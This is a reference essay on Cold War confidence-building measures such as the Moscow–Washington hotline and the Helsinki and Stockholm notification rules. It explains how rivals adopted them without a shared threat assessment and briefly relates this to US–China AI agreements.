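# Cold War confidence-building measures that required no shared threat assessment, and their use for AI

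## What the rivals agreed on and what they disputed

A confidence-building measure is an arrangement between rivals, such as a message link, a rule of conduct or an advance notice, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union accepted several such measures to guard against unintended war, which neither government seeks and which begins through accident, unauthorised action or misreading. Three agreements matter most here. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, a permanent direct link between Washington and Moscow for urgent messages. In May 1972 they signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas, or INCSEA, which set rules of conduct for warships and military aircraft that meet at sea. In September 1987 they agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, permanently staffed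 offices in each capital that exchange agreed notices.

The two governments reached these agreements without a common threat assessment, meaning a shared judgement of what the danger is, how likely it is and who would cause it. The United States and China have since taken up similar measures for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 they issued a statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions, and in September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents.

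### What the term covers

A confidence-building measure lets each side keep all its weapons, whereas an arms limit caps or bans weapons. Verification means checking that a promise is kept, for example with inspectors or satellites, and a government may want it for an arms treaty or for a simple notice of a military exercise. An alliance binds states that already agree on whom they fear, while the parties to a confidence-building measure usually fear each other.

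States were using confidence-building measures before they called them that. In the early 1960s diplomats spoke of "collateral measures", a loose label for steps short of disarmament. Charles Stelle, an American delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, applied it in August 1963 to both the hotline and the new treaty banning most nuclear tests. The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomacy through *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. Its thirty-five signatories were the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania.

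The Helsinki signatories wanted to reduce the danger of armed conflict and of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities", particularly where governments lacked clear and timely information. They set a reporting threshold of 25,000 troops and undertook, on a voluntary basis, to notify one another at least 21 days before any manoeuvre that exceeded it. Each notification gave the purpose of the exercise, the states and forces taking part, the area and the expected dates. The signatories dealt with disarmament under a separate heading, in one paragraph with no figures. American officials, in a briefing paper in the Ford Library, described the notifications and the exchange of observers as "modest but significant" and noted that the smaller European countries had urged them.

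Eleven years later, the same thirty-five states tightened the scheme in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a manoeuvre | 21 days | 42 days |
| Reporting threshold | more than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
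| Foreign observers | voluntary invitation | compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km in from the European frontier | everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection | none | on request, with no right of refusal, up to three a year in each country |

Reaching agreement took more than two and a half years. According to the U.S. Department of State's introduction to the *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986), the delegates spent most of the first eighteen months arguing about the purpose of the conference. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a largely declaratory text, while NATO members wanted concrete procedures. A substantive result seemed possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept on-site inspection. Even then, the delegates had to stop the conference clock on the evening of their 19 September deadline,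 and they finished on the 22nd.

The Stockholm inspection rules are an early example of a measure that works without a common view of the danger. A state that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection, giving its reasons. The other state had to agree within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36, even if it disputed those reasons. The inspectors checked compliance with the agreed measures, and neither side had to accept a ceiling on its forces. One rule came close to an arms limit by barring exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless the state had given about two years' notice. This made it harder to pass off a surprise concentration of troops as training, but it did not require any state to reduce its forces.

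### How Washington and Moscow saw the danger in the early 1960s

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighty-Third Meeting* (1962) gives both sides' positions on 26 November 1962, a month after the Cuban missile crisis. Arthur Dean, for the United States, and the Soviet delegate, who was in the chair, both said the world had just approached the "abyss" of nuclear war, but they gave opposite accounts of why. Dean pointed to clandestine efforts to gain military advantage. The Soviet delegate said that Washington had used a few launching pads, meant to defend Cuba from invasion, as a pretext for taking the world to the brink, and he credited his own government with averting war. In its December communiqué, NATO (1962) credited the "firmness and restraint" of the United States.

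Neither government had one fixed view of how a war would begin. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recounts in *Hot Line Agreements* that the Soviet Union was the first to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack, in 1954, and also voiced concern about accidental war. Yet the Soviet draft disarmament treaty of March 1962 contained nothing on surprise attack, miscalculation or accident. The American programme of September 1961 addressed these dangers together. It proposed advance notice of manoeuvres, observation posts at transport centres and air bases, and a commission to study further risks, including "failure of communication".

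By November 1962 Dean was arguing that war by accident, miscalculation or failed communication should be treated as a separate subject, one ready for early agreement. The Soviet delegate instead talked about the possibility of someone "unleashing" a nuclear war, which is a deliberate act, and judged proposals by whether they removed that possibility. When the Americans offered to begin disarmament by cutting delivery vehicles, the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons, by 30 per cent, he replied that the remaining 70 per cent could still deliver a devastating strike, so the cut would not even reduce the threat.

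American opinion was less settled than Dean made it sound. The United States had included rapid and reliable communications between heads of government in its draft treaty outline in April 1962. That July a reporter asked President Kennedy about a direct telephone line to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy replied that the problem at present was not communications but "a difference of viewpoint" (reproduced in Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*). Outside government, Goldstein and Miller expected the probability of accidental war to multiply along with the arsenals. In *Accidental War*, an essay of the period, they worried more about the fallible people in charge of the weapons than about defects in the weapons, and thought the chances of human error impossible to quantify.

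The rivals disagreed more deeply about what made the situation dangerous. Western governments blamed secrecy. The NATO communiqué stressed that the missiles had gone into Cuba secretly, and Dean concluded from the crisis that agreements on national security could not rest on good faith alone. The Soviet delegate blamed foreign bases, quoting Khrushchev's complaint in his letter to Kennedy of 27 October that American rockets in Britain, Italy and Turkey encircled the Soviet Union. He also saw the West's remedy, more openness, as a further threat. He said Western plans for inspection amounted to a scheme to "legalize espionage". One of them would have opened 30 per cent of a country's territory to inspection at the first stage of disarmament, which in the Soviet case meant an area the size of the United States.

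The Soviet remedy had no better reception in Washington. In *Letter From Gates to Herter*, Thomas Gates, President Eisenhower's defense secretary, had sorted possible measures into those the United States could negotiate at once and those it should leave alone for the time being. He put ways of making accidental war less likely in the first group and foreign bases in the second.

The rivals also disputed whether measures against accidental war were worth having without disarmament. In July 1962 Moscow adopted several American ideas: exchanges of military missions, better communications between heads of government and advance notice of large military movements. It added a ban on joint manoeuvres by two or more states. But it wrote these measures into its treaty on general and complete disarmament, and FAS describes them as "not separable" from the rest of the programme. In November the Soviet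 delegate, speaking as chairman, warned the committee against letting "secondary questions" divert it.

Dean drew the opposite conclusion from the same overlap. He told the committee that both governments had already put three of these measures in writing, so a long debate about whether they were desirable seemed unnecessary, and the delegates should move on to how to carry them out. On 12 December the United States submitted a working paper under which governments could adopt such measures as a group or one at a time. The Soviet reply on bases had not changed. A report of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament records that in February 1963 the Soviet Union proposed that states renounce the use of foreign territory for strategic launchers.

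Moscow then dropped its condition for one measure, the communications link. In early April 1963 the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin announced at a plenary session that his government accepted the link, and within days he and Stelle were meeting privately about it, according to a Geneva dispatch in the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*. They signed the agreement on 20 June. In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy (1963) described the link as a first step to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". Moscow could sign without adopting that account of the danger. In late August a speaker in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament who backed the Soviet programme still called the removal of foreign bases essential to ending the threat of nuclear war.

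The speeches are better evidence of the positions each government was prepared to defend than of what its leaders privately feared, because both superpowers were competing for the approval of the eight non-aligned countries on the committee. Khrushchev and Kennedy may have been closer in their views after October 1962 than their delegates' speeches suggest. Still, neither government made the hotline conditional on the other giving up its public account of the danger.

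### Disagreement about intentions, likelihood and cause

The Geneva quarrels combined kinds of disagreement that can occur separately. One was disagreement about intentions, or what the rival means to do. In the weeks before the hotline signing, Tsarapkin told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the Western powers' refusal of a non-aggression pact disproved their claim that NATO was purely defensive. Exchanging technical information would not have settled that argument, because each side interpreted the other's conduct according to what it already believed.

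Disagreement about likelihood concerns how probable a disaster is and how much a given measure would change the odds. Allies, and even colleagues in the same ministry, can disagree in this way. The early record contains little about it. Dean thought a few procedures could usefully lower the risk of accidental war while the weapons stayed where they were, and the Soviet delegate thought the danger would last as long as the weapons did, but neither offered anything like an estimate.

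Rivals can disagree about what would cause the disaster, such as a misread signal or a deliberate order, hidden missiles or foreign bases. This kind of disagreement most affects the choice of remedy, because a government that fears secrecy will ask for inspectors, while one that fears encirclement will ask its rival to withdraw from its foreign bases.

Two governments can agree that a false alarm might start a war while each suspects the other of planning an attack. They can also trust each other's intentions reasonably well but disagree about whether false alarms are common enough to be worth addressing. A measure that can work despite one of these disagreements may fail because of the other, so it matters which of them a proposed agreement leaves unresolved.

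Dean came close to saying how an agreement might get past all of them. He told the committee that, whatever had led Khrushchev to start the crisis, both sides had afterwards shown wise statesmanship, and that the two powers could agree when each had enough incentive. He rested his case on interests and did not explain Khrushchev's motives. Both governments plainly dreaded nuclear war, but that shared dread falls well short of a shared threat assessment, because it leaves open who would start the war, how, and with what probability. What else did the two sides need to share before both would accept a message link, a set of rules for ships and a pair of notification centres?

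## Why governments with different estimates of a danger can accept the same measure

In theory, rival governments needed to agree on very little. Each could accept a measure because it expected to be better off with it, even if the two started from quite different assumptions.

### A simple model of acceptance

The following model is an illustration devised for this reference. A government accepts a measure when

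p × d × L > c + b

Here p is the government's own estimate of the chance of an unintended clash in a given year, d is the share of such clashes that the measure would prevent, and L is the loss if one happens. On the right-hand side, c is what the government gives up each year under the measure, including any money, secrets or freedom of action, and b is any advantage it gains from leaving the risk in place. Its rival makes the same calculation with its own figures, and neither has to show its calculation to the other.

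Suppose two governments both expect a clash to cause a loss of 10,000 units and the measure to prevent 10% of clashes. The more worried government thinks the yearly chance of a clash is 2%, so it expects a gain of 0.02 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 20 units a year. The more sceptical one thinks the chance is 0.1%, so it expects a gain of 1 unit a year.

| | Worried government (gain 20) | Sceptical government (gain 1) |
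|---|---|---|
| Cheap measure (c = 0.5) | accepts | accepts |
| Costly measure (c = 10) | accepts | refuses |
| Cheap measure, but the sceptic gains 2 from the risk (b = 2) | accepts | refuses, since 1 is less than 2.5 |

Rearranging the condition shows that a government can accept a measure if its estimate of the danger, p, exceeds (c + b) / (d × L). For the cheap measure, this threshold is 0.05% a year, so governments that put the danger at 0.1%, 2% and 30% can all accept it without settling who is right. A cost of 10 would raise the threshold to 1%, and a stake of 2 in the risk would raise the sceptic's threshold from 0.05% to 0.25%.

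The disagreements aired in Geneva affect different terms in this calculation. Doubts about likelihood lower p or d, and their effects multiply. A government that puts the danger at 0.1% and also thinks the measure would prevent only one clash in a hundred expects a gain of 0.1 and refuses even the version with the low c, though it would have accepted with either doubt alone. A government that expects war to come by deliberate order will have a low p. Suspicion of the rival's intentions mostly raises c. Moscow thought Western inspectors would spy, which gave inspection a high c however useful it might be. A teletype line reveals almost nothing, so the same suspicion barely raises its c.

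A government that refuses a measure may still accept it if offered a concession in return. The burdensome measure gives the worried government a net gain of 10 and the sceptic a net loss of 9. Both would come out ahead if the worried government added a concession worth more than 9 to the sceptic and kept its own loss from making it below 10.

The model implies that when the possible loss is as large as nuclear war, almost any government should accept almost any measure with small drawbacks, but governments did not. Miller (2020) notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that a direct link had been suggested without success as early as 1958. He credits the change to the Cuban crisis, which showed both leaderships how slowly their messages travelled in an emergency. In the model's terms, p rose, and so did the share of clashes that a faster link might prevent. Moscow may also have had a reason to leave the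 risk in place. The danger of accidental war was an argument for general disarmament, and Soviet negotiators weakened that argument a little when they let the link go ahead by itself.

### Common interest without trust

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin held that the essential feature of arms control was recognising a common interest in military matters "even between potential enemies". Thirty years later, the political scientist Robert Jervis quoted the passage in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, calling the claim the fundamental postulate of the field and recalling how strange it had sounded. Even hardened cold warriors conceded that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about something, but most people saw the sharpest conflict in military policy. Schelling and Halperin saw a common interest there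 because both sides could lose a nuclear war.

Schelling had made much of this argument a year earlier. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) listed the interests the two enemies shared. Both wanted to avoid a war that began through false alarm, panic, misunderstanding or loss of control. Neither wanted a third country to drag it into a war, and both would be safer if striking first brought less advantage. Unless a government had already decided to attack, he argued, the common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He gave the example of ancient despots, who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. He suspected that open distrust might even help, because governments that pretend to trust each other find it harder to see what they both want.

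Schelling returned to the point in his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), in passages reproduced in Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026). Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian, describes a Greek commander in Persia who asked to meet his Persian counterpart so that personal contact could end their mutual suspicion. The Persians used the contact to kill the Greek leadership. Schelling thought the Greeks were wrong to suppose that they could make distrust safe only by replacing it with trust. Meeting in person is ruinous if the other side is treacherous, a danger that a cable between two capitals avoids.

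In the 1960 essay, Schelling also compares written agreements with informal restraint. If the terms are clear enough, governments can sign "without agreement on principles" and without understanding each other's motives. Informal restraint requires more understanding, because each side has to work out from the other's behaviour what it is offering and what it expects in return. Schelling imagined the United States shifting towards missile submarines, which were hard to destroy and so did not need to fire quickly, in the hope that Moscow would build similar forces. Soviet planners might not have realised that this was an offer. Rivals who disagree about the threat therefore have a particular reason to put their agreements in writing.

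Schelling thought some written agreements would be difficult. Limits on weapons require detailed analysis, and even experts disagree about it. A reconnaissance satellite might warn a country of an attack or help an attacker find targets, and new technology could reverse a judgment about its effect within a year. A single measure may also seem too lopsided to accept, while a larger package lets the biases cancel out. The Soviet Union proposed its own package, general and complete disarmament, and as long as it insisted on the whole package, it and the United States agreed on none of the parts.

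Arrangements for emergencies avoid some of these problems. Schelling proposed that the two governments agree in advance on who would contact whom, think through how each might reassure the other after a false alarm, and keep inspectors within a few hours' travel of where they might be needed. Agreeing on contacts required almost nothing of either government, but stationing inspectors required much more, and the 1963 hotline agreement did not include them.

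Schelling and Halperin also saw why a government might want to keep some of the risk, which is the b in the model. In a passage that Jervis quotes, they reason that if fear of total war helps to prevent local wars, an agreement that makes escalation less likely may make local wars more likely. They thought this could be acceptable. Jervis goes further, arguing that the chance of events getting out of hand makes leaders cautious and is also their main means of putting pressure on each other. Leaders who thought crises were safe would provoke more of them, or act more boldly during them, until the danger returned. That would also reduce d, since the measure would prevent some clashes but encourage others.

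The argument applied equally to the United States, which wanted the Soviet Union to fear that a conventional attack on Western Europe would turn nuclear. But Jervis places the limit at "a certain distant point", and the early measures fell far short of it. A message link leaves most of the danger in place, and therefore most of the leverage that comes from it.

### Agreeing on a practice while disputing the reasons

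The negotiators did what Sunstein (1995) describes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People in a legal dispute often agree on the outcome, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without settling fundamental principles. Two judges might both uphold a contract, one because promises bind and the other because trade needs predictable rules. Sunstein finds that when people cannot agree on an abstract principle, they move to something more particular.

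Arthur Dean urged the committee in Geneva to move from discussing the merits of the measures to discussing how to carry them out. The delegates at Stockholm made that shift more slowly, after a long argument about the purpose of the conference.

Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extend the idea beyond the courts to many other parts of social life, including democratic debate. Extending it to hostile states is harder, because judges work within a common legal system and their ruling binds the parties whatever each judge's private reasons were. No court can compel two nuclear powers to comply, and either can stop once its own reasons no longer hold. Sunstein's account helps explain how enemies agree on a text, but explaining why they keep to it requires returning to the model and assuming that each side continues to expect a gain.

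In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They proposed it to two camps of researchers and advocates, one concerned with AI's present harms and the other with more distant and uncertain ones. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they think such an agreement suits cases where the available evidence seems unlikely to settle the theoretical dispute and both camps share an urgent practical problem. The camps disagree about which dangers deserve attention, but neither camp is itself the danger that the other fears. Washington and Moscow were in a harder position because each regarded the other as the main threat.

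### The belief that both sides had to hold

Calling a problem urgent is already a judgement about danger. To accept any of these measures, both governments had to believe that unintended war was possible and would be bad for both of them. A critic could therefore argue that they did share a threat assessment, though a short one.

The critic is right that the two sides shared something. The model fails if either government sets p or L at zero, and Miller reads the hotline's existence as implicit recognition of a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe. But the two sides shared only a minimum, which is much less than a shared threat assessment. In the worked example, both governments believe that the yearly chance of a clash is above 0.05%. Their estimates may still differ twentyfold, and they may disagree completely about who would cause a clash.

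Even this minimum was not guaranteed. Jervis finds it hard to name an inadvertent war, meaning one in which both sides, just after it began, would have preferred to return to the way things were. He argues that wars come mainly from political conflicts, and he sees much validity in the old Soviet complaint that American arms controllers dwelt on the military causes of war and neglected the wider relationship. A government persuaded by this could reasonably set p at 0.01%. Its expected gain would then be 0.1, and it would reject the measure despite its small burden.

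Scholars do not agree on what causes war either, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). The paper adds that people who blame dangerous states want arms control to preserve an advantage over those states, which is a different aim from reducing a risk both sides run.

Jervis's own account of the Cuban missile crisis partly answers his historical point. A local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over the island against Moscow's wishes, which convinced Kennedy that he could not let the crisis go on. According to a biographer whom Jervis quotes, Kennedy's urgency came more from fear of human error than from fear of Khrushchev's intentions. No war followed, so the episode does not count as an inadvertent war, but both governments had good reason afterward to put the chance of one well above zero. Even a small chance of so large a loss is enough to justify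 measures against it.

The signatures are weaker evidence of a common belief than they look, because a government can benefit from the act of signing. In Geneva, both superpowers wanted the approval of the non-aligned countries. A government that values that approval at 1 unit and the drawbacks of the measure at 0.5 would sign even if it thought unintended war impossible. It would then have little reason to staff the link or answer calls. This matters for agreements with China, whose officials have agreed to crisis channels but often left American calls unanswered.

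### Whether messages between enemies can change anything

Another objection is that the measure may not matter even if both sides sign it. Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing to send it and is not bound by it. A government planning an attack and a government afraid of one would both send reassuring messages, so the recipient learns nothing from them and should ignore them. A channel that carries only such messages would have a d of zero.

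Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model an arms race as a game in which two governments decide simultaneously whether to buy new weapons. Nearly every government would prefer that neither bought them, but would buy if it expected the other to. A very few would buy regardless. Each government knows its own cost of arming, k, but not its rival's. Let H be the harm to a government that does not arm when its rival does, and F(k) the probability that the rival's cost is k or lower. If F(k) × H is at least k for every possible k, both governments are certain to arm, however rare the governments that would buy regardless.

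Suppose the costs of arming are spread evenly from 0 to 80 and H is 100. The few governments that would arm regardless have the lowest costs. Governments with slightly higher costs arm for fear of them, those with higher costs again arm for fear of that second group, and so on up the scale. A government with a cost of 40 expects the half of its possible rivals with lower costs to arm. Its average loss from staying unarmed would be 50, which is more than its cost of arming, so it arms too.

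Baliga and Sjöström then let the two governments exchange non-binding messages, hawkish or dovish, before choosing whether to arm. The peaceful majority sends the dovish message, and so do aggressors, who hope to catch the other side unarmed. Fairly tough governments, which mainly want to match whatever their rival does, send the hawkish one. If both messages are hawkish, neither government arms. If one is hawkish and the other dovish, both arm. If both are dovish, only an aggressor arms. A dovish message shows that the sender isn't one of the fairly tough governments, through which fear of the aggressors had spread to everyone else, though it doesn't prove good faith. If aggressors are rare enough, exchanging messages reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

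Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge limits to this result. Talk does not help if striking first is so advantageous that governments would do it even against a peaceful rival. A government can also exploit talk. They cite the naval accord of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to hold the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to keep his word. They also hold that cheap talk cannot be the solution when the underlying problem is a faulty warning system. This limit is the most serious one for a hotline, since false alarms were among the dangers that Schelling most wanted to guard against.

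His proposals of 1960 suggest a way round this. He wanted each government to think in advance about what reassurance it could demand if it received ambiguous evidence, and to have inspectors close enough to confirm within hours that a reported accident really was an accident. A government has more reason to believe a message it can check, because a lie would soon be exposed. It can likewise check the other side's notice of a missile test or military exercise against its own satellite and radar data.

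There is also some evidence that leaders pay attention to private statements. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) applies statistical learning methods to more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. Private Soviet statements affected the White House's judgements of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, although in theory a government risks little by making a false statement in private. Material actions affected those judgements more than either kind of statement. The study covers one crisis and one side's perceptions, and a message that changes minds may still be false. But its findings do not fit the strong version of the objection, that recipients ignore such messages.

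Miller accepts that a hotline can carry threats and lies as easily as reassurance, and that leaders have used the Moscow link to apply pressure. He also cites the criticism that hotlines work only when each side trusts the other to have an interest in resolving the crisis. This requires much less trust than believing the other side is honest, and it is close to Schelling's exception for a government already bent on attack. A government can't be sure in advance that its rival will have that interest, but a message link is cheap enough to install anyway.

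## The Moscow–Washington hotline: a link for urgent messages between leaders

At about 9:45 a.m. Washington time (4:45 p.m. in Moscow) on 26 October 1962, the American embassy in Moscow received a private letter from Khrushchev. The letter appeared to offer to remove the missiles from Cuba in return for a promise not to invade. Embassy staff translated it, encoded it and cabled it in sections, which reached the State Department between about 6 p.m. and 9 p.m. Kennedy therefore waited some eleven hours for the full text.

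The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States withdraw its missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev used the radio because it was quicker than his diplomats, and he used it again on 28 October to announce the withdrawal from Cuba.

Soviet diplomats in Washington depended on a Western Union messenger to collect their coded telegrams, and later recalled praying that he wouldn't stop on the way to chat with a girl. According to Realtime1960s, the State Department had no direct line to its embassy in Moscow and sent most of its urgent messages by commercial cable and radio.

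A faster link would have solved only part of the problem. Miller describes Kennedy and his advisers facing two contradictory letters and basing their decisions on guesses about what Moscow intended. The letters contradicted each other because Khrushchev had changed his terms, which a faster link could not have prevented. But a direct line could have spared both leaders hours of not knowing whether the other had answered.

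### What Washington offered and what Moscow took

At the 91st meeting of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, on 12 December 1962, the United States submitted a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. In passages that Miller quotes, the American drafters argued that governments in a crisis can easily see provocation where none was meant or take an accident for a deliberate act. They feared that such mistakes "may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". They proposed six measures:

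- advance notice of major military movements and manoeuvres
- observation posts at ports, railway stations, road junctions and possibly airfields
- wider observation by aircraft, mobile ground teams and overlapping radars
- exchanges of military missions, meaning groups of officers stationed in the other country
- rapid communications links between major capitals
- an international commission to study further ways of reducing the risk

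Moscow still wanted better communications, military missions and notice of movements only as parts of general disarmament. By the following summer, it had dropped that condition only for the communications link.

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-Second Meeting* (1963) shows Charles Stelle still trying, on 16 August, to interest the Soviet delegation in the other measures. He said the United States would accept ground observation posts without the aircraft or radars. He also asked whether Moscow still tied such posts to troop reductions in certain areas and to a zone free of nuclear weapons. Semyon Tsarapkin first discussed a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which he said would prejudice neither side, and then freezing or cutting military budgets. Later in the meeting, he confirmed that measures against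 surprise attack would have to come with some partial disarmament.

The two governments disagreed about observation posts because they saw the danger differently. A few observers at a railway junction could have warned of a secret build-up, but they would have done nothing about the forces already in West Germany, and the posts would have let foreigners watch Soviet trains.

When Tsarapkin accepted the link on 5 April 1963, he gave little explanation for separating it from general disarmament. The most likely reason is that it required little of Moscow. It brought no foreign officers onto Soviet soil, disclosed no troop movements, and left Moscow free to keep attacking Western policy. On 26 April, when the American delegate first told the committee that an agreement might be near, the Soviet delegate made a fierce speech against the Western powers. On 21 June, the day after the signing, he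 rejected a Mexican draft treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of space. Khrushchev also had a practical motive, because he had recently had to negotiate an end to the Cuban missile crisis by radio broadcast.

### The memorandum of June 1963

The *Memorandum of Understanding* that Stelle and Tsarapkin signed on 20 June has three short paragraphs and a technical annex. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". Each promised to keep its own end working continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. Neither promised to reply or to use the link in any particular situation.

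The negotiators did not define an emergency. According to FAS, the American working paper had argued that listing every situation in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. Its one example, which the negotiators left out, was a military crisis that seemed to threaten either country directly and was moving too fast for normal consultation. The paper added that using the link for other matters would not make it less effective.

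Leaving out a list of emergencies made agreement easier. The two governments would have had to decide whether to include an alert at an American base in Turkey or a Soviet move against West Berlin, and each would have wanted the other's behaviour on the list. The memorandum's operative text also does not say how war might start, unlike the announcement Kennedy issued in Washington the same day.

The annex was far more precise:

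| | Terms of the annex |
|---|---|
| Main circuit | A full-time telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki |
| Reserve circuit | A full-time radio link through Tangier, normally for messages between operators |
| Languages | English from Washington, Russian from Moscow |
| Teleprinters | Four sets from each side to the other, with a year's spare parts, free of charge |
| Encryption machines | Four sets for the Moscow terminal, supplied by the United States at Soviet expense |
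| Cable rent | The United States pays for Washington–London and the Soviet Union for Moscow–Helsinki; they split London–Helsinki equally |

The negotiators chose teleprinters over telephones mainly because of translation. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that leaders on a telephone would have relied on an interpreter working at speed, whereas a written message gave them time to read carefully before replying. The historian Bernd Greiner gives a different reason in DW's *Ukraine war* (2023), saying that both governments wanted a link that outsiders could not tap. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. An Associated Press caption from August 1963, which Crypto Museum reproduces, describes this as a protection against translation errors, since the recipient's linguists could always check the original wording.

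The hotline let two governments that did not trust each other encrypt their messages without revealing the ciphers they used for their own secrets. The sending machine combined each message with random characters from a paper "keying tape", and the receiving machine needed a matching tape to recover the text. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and gave the matching copies to the other government's embassy in its capital, which sent them home.

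The annex also let the agencies running the link settle technical questions and agree on improvements between themselves, so engineers could fix a fault without further diplomatic talks in Geneva.

Technicians exchanged trial messages in late August. Realtime1960s' *Moscow-Washington Hot Line Up and Running* reports that, according to Soviet sources, the Moscow end was in the Kremlin near Khrushchev's office, and staff would forward copies of messages to him wherever he was. The American end was in the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and there was no red telephone on the president's desk. On 30 August, Washington sent the "quick brown fox" sentence, which uses every letter of the English alphabet, followed by the ten digits. The Soviet operators replied with a poetic description of the sun setting over Moscow, according to Crypto Museum. Operators then tested the link every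 day.

### One message from drafting to delivery

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Sinai coast. The US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, and Moscow might have concluded from the flights that the United States was entering the war on Israel's side.

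President Lyndon Johnson's staff drafted a short message to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. They wrote that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that the aircraft were flying only to investigate, and they asked him to inform those who needed to know. Pentagon operators typed the text into a teleprinter, the encryption machine combined it with the characters on an American keying tape, and the signal went by cable through London and Scandinavia. An American teleprinter in Moscow printed the message in English, and Soviet staff translated it and took it to Kosygin.

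Transmission on this system took only a few minutes, according to the Arms Control Association. Drafting, translating and deciding took the rest of the time. Kosygin's reply, in Russian, reached Washington about an hour after Johnson's message. Kosygin had passed the information on to President Nasser of Egypt.

The hotline worked much as its designers had hoped. FAS cites the handling of American fleet movements that week as proof of its worth. Johnson was reporting on his own forces, and Moscow could check what he said within minutes by watching where the aircraft went. Kosygin did not need to trust Johnson or agree with him about who had caused the war.

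### Criticism, broken cables and upgrades

Some Americans objected to the link from the start. In their 1964 platform, the Republicans accused the Democratic administration of alienating allies by opening a hotline "with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend", and listed this among policies they compared to the 1938 Munich agreement. The complaint about allies had some basis, as the N.Z. Press Association's April 1963 report on the negotiations ran under a headline describing Washington as cool towards British interest in the link.

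Allies need such a link less. American and British officials talked to each other constantly and were unlikely to attack each other by mistake. The agreement also left allies free to make their own arrangements with Moscow, as France did in 1966 and Britain in 1967. The comparison with Munich fits poorly too, since Britain and France gave up another country's territory there, while the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged equal numbers of teleprinters. Republican presidents later supported the link. Richard Nixon's government signed an agreement to modernise it in 1971, and Ronald Reagan proposed a further upgrade in 1983.

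A Finnish farmer ploughed through the hotline's cable in 1965, and a bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen. The radio circuit was the backup, but both circuits depended on ground equipment in third countries. The two governments were concerned about the hotline's reliability and survivability, so they set up a working group alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, their negotiations on nuclear weapons.

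| Agreed | Change | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| September 1971 | Two satellite circuits, one American-provided and one Soviet, with several terminals in each country | January 1978 |
| July 1984 | Facsimile machines, for faster messages and for maps, charts and drawings | 1986 |
| 2007 | A dedicated computer network for e-mail | January 2008 |

When the satellite circuits opened, the operators closed the radio link but kept the telegraph cable as a backup. The governments updated the 1984 agreement through an exchange of notes in 1988. In a companion agreement of 1971, they had agreed to report certain nuclear accidents to each other, and the risk reduction centres later took on this reporting.

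Both governments kept working on the hotline in 1983 and 1984, when relations were close to their worst since 1962. Negotiations on the facsimile upgrade opened in Moscow in August 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and in November the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. The hotline negotiators met again in Washington in January 1984 and in Moscow in April, and signed an agreement in Washington in July.

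### The record of use

Neither government has published a full list of when it used the hotline. Most of what is known comes from memoirs and declassified documents, which are more likely to cover episodes that someone wanted to describe. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States first used the hotline when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, and leaders used it several times during the Reagan administration.

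The June 1967 war is the best documented case. Kosygin wrote first, on the morning of 5 June, a few hours after Israel attacked Egypt. He called for an end to the fighting and hoped the United States would influence Israel. Johnson replied about an hour later that he would use his influence to end the fighting. Miller counts twenty messages during the war, most of them about a ceasefire. Neither leader had used the link in the tense weeks before the war, when it might have done more good.

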